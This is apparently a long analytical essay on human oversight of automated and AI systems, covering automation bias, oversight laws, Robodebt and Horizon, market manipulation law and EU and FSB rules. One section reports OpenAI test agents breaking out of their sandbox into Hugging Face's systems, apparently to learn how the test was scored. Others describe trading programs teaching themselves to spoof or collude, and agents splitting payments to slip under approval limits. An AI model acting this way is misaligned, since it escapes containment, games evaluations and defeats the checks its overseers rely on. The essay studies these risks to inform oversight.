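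Training does not seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six invented patients in the summer of 2025, after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other half, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by the errors.

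In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave included people who worked alone on reasoning problems and got about 46% right. Accuracy rose to 71% when a chatbot gave correct answers and fell to 31% when it gave wrong ones, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Paying people for right answers and telling them how they had done changed their overall performance, but wrong advice still lowered it.

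The size of the bias depends heavily on who takes part and what the researchers count. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested cadets at the US military academy at West Point and young members of the public, who had a few seconds to identify aircraft. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue.

| People | Cases counted | How often wrong advice prevailed |
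|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave's participants | Those where they opened the chat and it was wrong | About 80% |
| Chanda and colleagues' doctors | Those where the doctor was right and the AI wrong | 35% |
| Kahn and colleagues' public sample | Easy tasks with wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues' cadets | The same | 8% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* experts | All assessments with AI support | 7% |

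The 7% is low mainly because it is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The experts switched to the AI's side of a medical threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

People also reject correct advice. Both groups in Kahn and colleagues' study did so in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The researchers cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting correct information from their own combat system. The Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake, so a general instruction to trust the machine less would not have been safe in both cases. Training may explain the cadets' better results, but so may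 other differences between the groups. The academy ran its experiment three years after the public one, and the public sample came from nine countries.

Incentives probably explain some of the differences. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, while several of the other studies used online workers with little reason to be careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer with 29 seconds per claim is in a similar position.

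Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a coloured light that rated its advice on each case. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. The light's ratings came from three other language models, so the warnings would probably fail on mistakes that all the models share.

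### Rules that require a person

Many governments require a person to oversee decisions that software makes or recommends. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some forbid software from deciding alone, others rely on officials being free to overrule it, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argued that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask.

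People who can overrule a program may not use that power well. In several American jurisdictions, judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the program's output may not help, because in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that such rules legitimise systems that governments should not use at all. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty program by saying that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

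Green's evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. He cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors, and the dermatologists became more accurate overall, although they sometimes deferred when they shouldn't have. But his remedy doesn't depend on people being bad at oversight. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to let the public review that evidence. The insurer with ten reviewers would have trouble producing it.

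### Lost skills and the cost of stopping

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation often leaves people with the hardest parts of a task while taking away the practice they need to do them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues provides some evidence from colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that may become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the drop.

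A firm can also lose the staff who used to do the work. Suppose the insurer dismisses its claims staff and later discovers that the program wrongly refuses 1% of claims. Hiring and training replacements takes 60 working days. If the insurer switched the program off at once, 600,000 claims would be waiting by then. If it left the program on, 6,000 customers would be wrongly refused. A manager who knows about the fault could reasonably keep the program running, and most customers might agree. The insurer gave up its ability to stop the program without a large backlog when it dismissed the staff, which may have been years before anyone found the fault.

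### Three simple programs that people failed to control

Human control can weaken even without advanced AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple arithmetic. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half, would seem to have left A$1,000 unreported in every fortnight on benefits.

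Officials used to investigate such mismatches, often by contacting employers. The scheme largely removed this step and left people to disprove the debt, which allowed it to grow from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and tribunal members later ruled against debts based on it, but the government continued the scheme. It wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

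In Britain, the Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, made by Fujitsu, which sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 branch managers, many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts reviewed the cases, but they started by presuming that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the managers couldn't get the records they needed to provide that evidence. Fujitsu's staff knew of faults and could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. The High Court found in 2019 that the software could have caused the shortfalls.

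Crosscheck, a program run by the state of Kansas, compared voter rolls across American states to find people registered twice. It matched records with the same first name, last name and date of birth. Suppose two states each have 2,000 voters called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 60 years. That makes 4 million possible pairs with one voter from each state, and about one pair in 21,900 will share a birth date by chance. The program would therefore report about 180 matches even if none of these voters were registered in both states.

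Sharad Goel and colleagues measured the problem in *One Person, One Vote* (2020), using records from states that also shared Social Security numbers. They estimated that canceling the older registration in each matched pair, as had been suggested, could impede about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. Even a careful official who received only names and birth dates could not have told legitimate votes from double votes. Indiana passed a law in 2017 that let officials cancel registrations without first notifying the voter, but a federal court blocked it.

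### How long it took to notice AI agents

The clearest recent case of lost oversight occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a large group of AI agents. Many of the agents broke out of their isolated environment and, without being asked, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how OpenAI scored the test.

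The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Hugging Face detected and contained it, largely with its own AI-based defences, and disclosed it on 16 July (Institute for Security and Technology, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*). Hugging Face also told the FBI, without knowing who was responsible (Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, 2026). OpenAI, which was running the test, did not find out that the attackers were probably its own agents until 20 July, days after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion.

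In a separate case, OpenAI reportedly did not learn until August that its agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June.

Investigators had the records but faced the same problem as the insurer. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and at two minutes each, one person would need more than 290 eight-hour days to read them. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes a dispute over what the records mean. Some people see the beginnings of a machine society, while security sceptics see badly isolated software with too many privileges. The sceptics' reading is less dramatic but no more reassuring about supervision, because a bank that buys OpenAI's models has far less expertise in them than OpenAI does. However, a bank would normally give its agents narrower tasks and less freedom than a test of hacking skills requires.

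### Gradual disempowerment or normal technology

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of a whole society in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and workers spend their wages on things they want. If AI does the work more cheaply, less money reaches workers and companies have less reason to produce for them. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens.

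Competition pushes firms to give up human oversight, as in Andrew Critch's story of automated companies. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate. Rich companies can then influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. In the milder version of the scenario, people remain well off but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the severe version, they can't afford land or energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use.

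The argument is theoretical, and every step depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in nearly all work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI. They agree that if a person must approve every action, either the approval becomes a formality or the system loses out to a less safe alternative. But they consider this an extreme form of oversight and note that people can also audit systems, restrict their access, make their actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop them automatically. They predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of such control, largely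 because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

Self-driving cars offer some support for the idea that markets reward caution. Waymo was cautious and now leads the market, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and closed. But market pressure works best when a system's owner pays for its mistakes. Robodebt's errors brought the government money, and Horizon's errors forced branch managers to pay for shortfalls that didn't exist. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces failed in social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm, and they want regulation to fill such gaps. Courts and public inquiries eventually corrected both scandals, but Horizon's victims waited about twenty years.

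*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first can still diverge from earlier technologies later. The logic is fair, but it gives no reason to expect that AI will diverge.

More use of AI agents would fit both views, so surveys of adoption cannot show which is right unless they also record how much authority the agents have. Following firms that remove human checks would be more informative. If these firms keep taking customers from more careful rivals even after serious failures, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right about competition. If they lose licences, insurance or customers after failures, and the survivors restore the checks, the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. A lasting fall in labour's share of income, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, would also support Kulveit and colleagues' view, although other things could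 cause it.

Firms could produce better evidence themselves by switching off their agents for a week and recording what their staff can still do. Passing this test every year while delegating more would be a good sign that people can still take over. If firms repeatedly failed it but kept delegating, the insurer's dilemma would already be common.

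## What laws and technical limits can do

A firm that drops human checks because its rivals have done so may restore them if a law requires it or makes the firm pay for the harm its programs do. But legislators wrote most of the law on manipulation for people, who usually know what they are trying to achieve, whereas a program that learns to spoof can send a false signal that nobody intended.

### Who is liable when a program teaches itself to spoof

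Suppose a trading firm trains a program to maximise profit in a simulator where other traders respond to its orders. The program learns to spoof, as Byrd's did. The firm then connects it to a real exchange. Nobody at the firm asked for the spoofing or has noticed it.

In American futures markets, the firm would have a good defence. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", and the CFTC stated in 2013 that recklessness is not enough. Prosecutors often prove intent through what people said to each other. In November 2015, a Chicago jury convicted the high-frequency trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after the programmer who built his software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy". No one could give such testimony if the only instruction to the AI system was to make money.

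A court can't convict a program, and a company's intent normally comes from the people who act for it. One could still argue that the program intended to cancel its bids, because its table ranks cancelling above leaving them in place, and anyone who read the table could predict the cancellation before the program placed the order. Joe Hall, a partner at an American law firm, argues in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that AI agents threaten a doctrine "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market".

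Other American rules require less than intent. The CFTC's general anti-fraud rule covers reckless conduct, and most courts read the main securities fraud rule the same way. A firm that trains a profit-seeking program without testing it for spoofing has a weaker excuse now that researchers have published several warnings. Once an exchange has warned the firm about its orders, managers who leave the program running can hardly claim they didn't know. Firms registered with the CFTC must also supervise their trading diligently, whatever they intended, but many firms that trade only their own money don't have to register.

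The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and the regulator need not prove intent. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice the regulator accepts. That would be hard if it could not explain why its program placed the orders. Britain kept much the same rule after leaving the EU.

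| Who might be liable | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The trading firm | Probably not for spoofing, but possibly for reckless fraud or poor supervision | Probably, with a maximum fine of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover |
| A manager who asked only for profit | Only with knowledge or recklessness, or for poor supervision | Possibly a fine; EU law requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases |
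| An outside developer | Only for knowingly helping | Usually only to its customer, under their contract |

Developers' legal liability is uncertain even when a human trader uses their software to spoof. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Navinder Sarao, the London spoofer. In 2019 a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

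Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, examined what happens to market abuse law when a program discovers manipulation by itself. In a summary, Azzutti and Stiehl (2021) wrote that intent and causation, the traditional basis for liability, can "cease to function" when the program is autonomous and opaque. Their argument about intent is strong for American spoofing law and European criminal cases, but weaker for European fines. Causation is a problem in both the United States and Europe, because several learning programs may respond to one another and no single order may explain the final price.

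The European rule also doesn't remove the need to interpret orders. Honest market makers cancel most of their orders, so a cancellation alone doesn't prove manipulation. *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (Pegden, 2024) explains that Britain's FCA may infer manipulative intent from trading data when it has no other evidence. For a self-taught program, the same data could show that its orders gave a false signal, but would wrongly suggest that somebody planned it. Investigators also have to find the orders first. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* expresses doubt that EU rules deter manipulation by AI, partly because trading there is spread over many countries and exchanges.

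No regulator is publicly known to have punished a firm for manipulation that its program learned on its own. Recent cases involve strategies that people designed. In July 2025, for example, India's securities regulator temporarily barred the American firm Jane Street from trading in India and impounded about $570 million. It accused the firm of pushing up an index of bank shares while holding larger bets that the index would fall. Jane Street denied manipulation and called the trades ordinary arbitrage.

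A stricter law could make owners pay for any manipulation by their programs, however careful they had been. This would give firms a reason to test for spoofing and to build the fine into the program's reward. But it would also punish firms that had done everything a regulator could reasonably ask, and it might discourage small firms from using learning programs. In 2018, the American lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a compromise in which courts would require less proof of intent the more freedom the owner had given the program and the less transparent it was.

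### Competition law without an agreement

Competition law has a wider gap. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Both apply to cartels that use software. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with rivals and writing code to carry out the agreement.

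If two Q-learning programs each keep prices high because that is more profitable, they have not made an agreement. The US Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful", and EU courts let companies adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. A practical reason for this is that a judge can order two managers to stop meeting, but can't sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road when setting its own.

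Recent enforcement has focused on competitors that share a supplier. The US Justice Department sued RealPage for using landlords' confidential data in software that recommends rents to them. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using rivals' non-public data to recommend current rents and to train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old. A California law on shared pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026, but its ban on using one as part of a conspiracy still applies only where a conspiracy exists. These measures would not affect the trading programs that Dou and colleagues studied, which used only market data and their own profits.

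The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that the law should instead prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing a rival that cuts its price. A regulator could test for punishment by forcing one program to cut its price and checking how the other responds, as Tran and Yu did. But such a ban would catch only one of their two trained pairs of language models, because in the other pair neither program would have punished a cut. A broader ban on high profits would catch both pairs, but also firms whose high profits came from a better product.

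Market abuse law might help in finance, since the EU regulation also covers orders that hold a price at an "artificial" level. But a regulator would probably struggle to apply this to traders who keep prices from moving enough by placing small, genuine orders, because nobody has to trade on everything they know.

### What trading controls can stop

Automatic limits can be enforced without proving the intent behind a program's orders. They apply before an order reaches the exchange, on the exchange itself, and at the firm once something has gone wrong.

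EU firms that trade by algorithm must check each order before sending it. Their software rejects orders priced too far from the market or too large in value or number of shares, and it limits how many messages the firm can send. American brokers must run similar checks. Such limits would have reduced Knight Capital's loss in 2012. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the American rule.

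A well-placed spoof passes these checks. The false bid in the earlier example was a cent below the best price and worth $399,800, so a firm that rejects orders more than 5% from the market price or worth over $500,000 would accept it. Another control uses the ratio of orders to trades, which EU exchanges calculate by dividing the total volume of orders by the total volume of trades and subtracting one. The spoofer ordered 21,000 shares and traded 1,000, so its ratio was 20. But an honest market maker that replaces its quote 100 times for each trade has a ratio of 99, so a limit low enough to stop the spoofer would also stop the market maker.

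Exchanges restrict how far and how fast prices can move. After the Flash Crash, American regulators approved a rule that blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually more than 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 during the day stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

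A trading pause works by giving slower buyers time to arrive. In the earlier crash model, if enough buyers return, a further 1% shock could cause a total fall of 2% instead of 10%.

Pauses can also add to the disorder. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Without prices for the shares in a fund, traders found it harder to judge what the fund was worth. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it after four days of trading. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them, and on the last day the market closed after less than half an hour.

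EU firms must also have a kill function, which immediately cancels all their waiting orders on every exchange. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A program that sends 100 orders a second can send 500 in that time, and the kill function can't reverse orders that have already traded. If many firms use their kill functions at once, bids disappear when sellers need them, as happened when firms paused their programs in the Flash Crash. The market-wide kill switch that Breeden raised would carry the same risk.

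None of these controls prevents slow collusion. Traders who collude by holding back place smaller orders and move the price less, which the controls allow.

A law professor quoted by Euronews (2025) suggested that developers build circuit breakers into AI tools to stop them "even before the risk of manipulation occurs". These would offer limited protection because they would need to recognise manipulation and, like Byrd's detector, would miss any trick their designers had not thought of.

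EU rules also require firms to test that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. That is difficult when nobody can explain the algorithm's decisions. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists the EU trading rules that a lack of explainability may affect.

### European rules on AI and elections

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it "to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans canvassing routes. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), disregard the output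 and stop the system. Trading is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties do not apply to trading programs.

The EU has postponed the duties for election systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they will not be in force for the French presidential election in April 2027.

The word "intended" matters more than the delay. Under the act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A chatbot that a campaign commissions to win over undecided voters clearly qualifies, but a general assistant whose ordinary answers lean towards one candidate does not, nor does a program that ranks posts by how many people will respond to them. Yet a popular assistant with a weak slant could change as many votes as the campaign's chatbot.

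A separate part of the act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, whatever the AI's declared purpose. According to the act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. But the ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that wins votes with accurate facts would not meet these conditions, but one that makes up a third of its claims might, if a regulator could show that a changed vote is a significant harm. Whether it is remains unsettled.

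Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess serious risks from them. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice to help them comply, which includes harmful manipulation among those risks. The requirement applies even to models with no declared political use, but a developer looking for large-scale deception could overlook a small, steady slant.

The Digital Services Act deals more directly with influence that nobody requested. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections, including risks from their ranking programs. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this law in December 2024, after the annulled vote in Romania. But the platforms write the first assessment themselves, and outsiders can't easily tell what they left out.

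The EU's rules on political advertising have applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label that shows who paid for them and which election they concern. Advertisers may not target people using profiles based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy adverts about an election in the three months before it. Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU rather than comply. The rules cover only messages from political actors and messages "designed" to influence a vote or legislation, so a chatbot's unprompted slant again falls outside them.

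American law has a similar gap for false information about how to vote. Douglass Mackey posted images in 2016 that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring against people's right to vote, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. Prosecutors could not use that law to punish a man who posted false instructions, so they are very unlikely to succeed with it against a company whose chatbot mistakenly gives the wrong deadline.

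### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

Regulators can also ask firms to limit what an agent may do. The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published for consultation on 10 June, contained 12 practices. Four covered how a firm governs AI as a whole, six covered individual uses, and the last two covered cyber risks and outside suppliers.

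The tenth practice, on human oversight, contains most of the advice about agents. It recommends that firms list which actions an agent may never take and which need a person's approval. It also recommends keeping an agent away from other agents and outside systems until the firm is confident it can deal with them safely. For payments, the draft suggests requiring two approvals above a certain value and giving the agent no direct access to the payment system. It also advises firms to record which tools and data an agent uses, so that someone can notice when it searches more customer records than its task requires.

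To guard against weak human review, the draft advised firms to reward staff for the quality of their reviews and to investigate anyone who approves everything. Even where other AI systems do most of the monitoring, the firm and its staff remain accountable.

The final version appeared on 15 October and still had 12 practices, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), but the section on agents had become stricter. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that the board considers more intensive oversight critical for higher-risk uses. The board also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now says firms should recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret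 their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that an agent's abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, which is a good reason not to rely on a single test before deployment.

Dropping the comparison with employees was sensible, because managers can make two assumptions about traders that are not safe for two copies of a model. They can assume that a new trader knows fraud is wrong without being told, and that a second trader will not share all of the first one's faults.

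Approval triggers work best for rare, large actions, such as a transfer of £1 million. They work less well when an agent can reach the same result in small steps. If payments above £10,000 need approval, an agent can send £50,000 in six payments of less than £10,000, unless the firm also limits the daily total. A trigger based on completed transactions would also miss a spoofer's large bid, because the agent cancels the bid and no money changes hands.

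The practices are also voluntary. When the FSB published the draft, it said it did not intend to set an international standard and had not developed the practices to address the recent risks from the most advanced models. The practices would bind firms only if national regulators turned them into rules.

### Which limits match which mechanisms

The table lists each way AI could cause harm and the main limit on it. "None" means no specific legal or technical limit reliably addresses the behaviour when nobody intended it.

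| Mechanism | Main limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| A trader tells a program to spoof | Spoofing and market abuse laws | Orders that investigators fail to connect |
| A program teaches itself to spoof | EU ban on false signals | In the US, most cases without intent or recklessness |
| Programs hold back without an agreement | None | All of it |
| Programs inflate a price together with real orders | None; the EU rule on artificial prices is untested here | Probably most cases |
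| Similar programs sell together | Price bands, trading halts and kill functions | The similarity that caused the selling |
| A campaign builds a chatbot to win votes | AI Act duties from December 2027 and EU advertising rules | Campaigns outside the EU |
| A ranking program favours one side | Digital Services Act | Smaller platforms, and those outside the EU |
| A general assistant's answers favour one side | None, unless it meets the AI Act's test for banned manipulation | Small, steady slants |
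| A chatbot gives wrong voting information | None | Honest mistakes |
| Automated research misleads its readers | None; machine-checked proofs help in mathematics | Most other fields |
| Reviewers approve whatever an agent proposes | FSB practices; AI Act oversight duties for high-risk systems | Firms that ignore voluntary advice, and trading programs under the AI Act |
| An autonomous weapon selects the wrong target | National policies and the general laws of war | No treaty deals specifically with such weapons |
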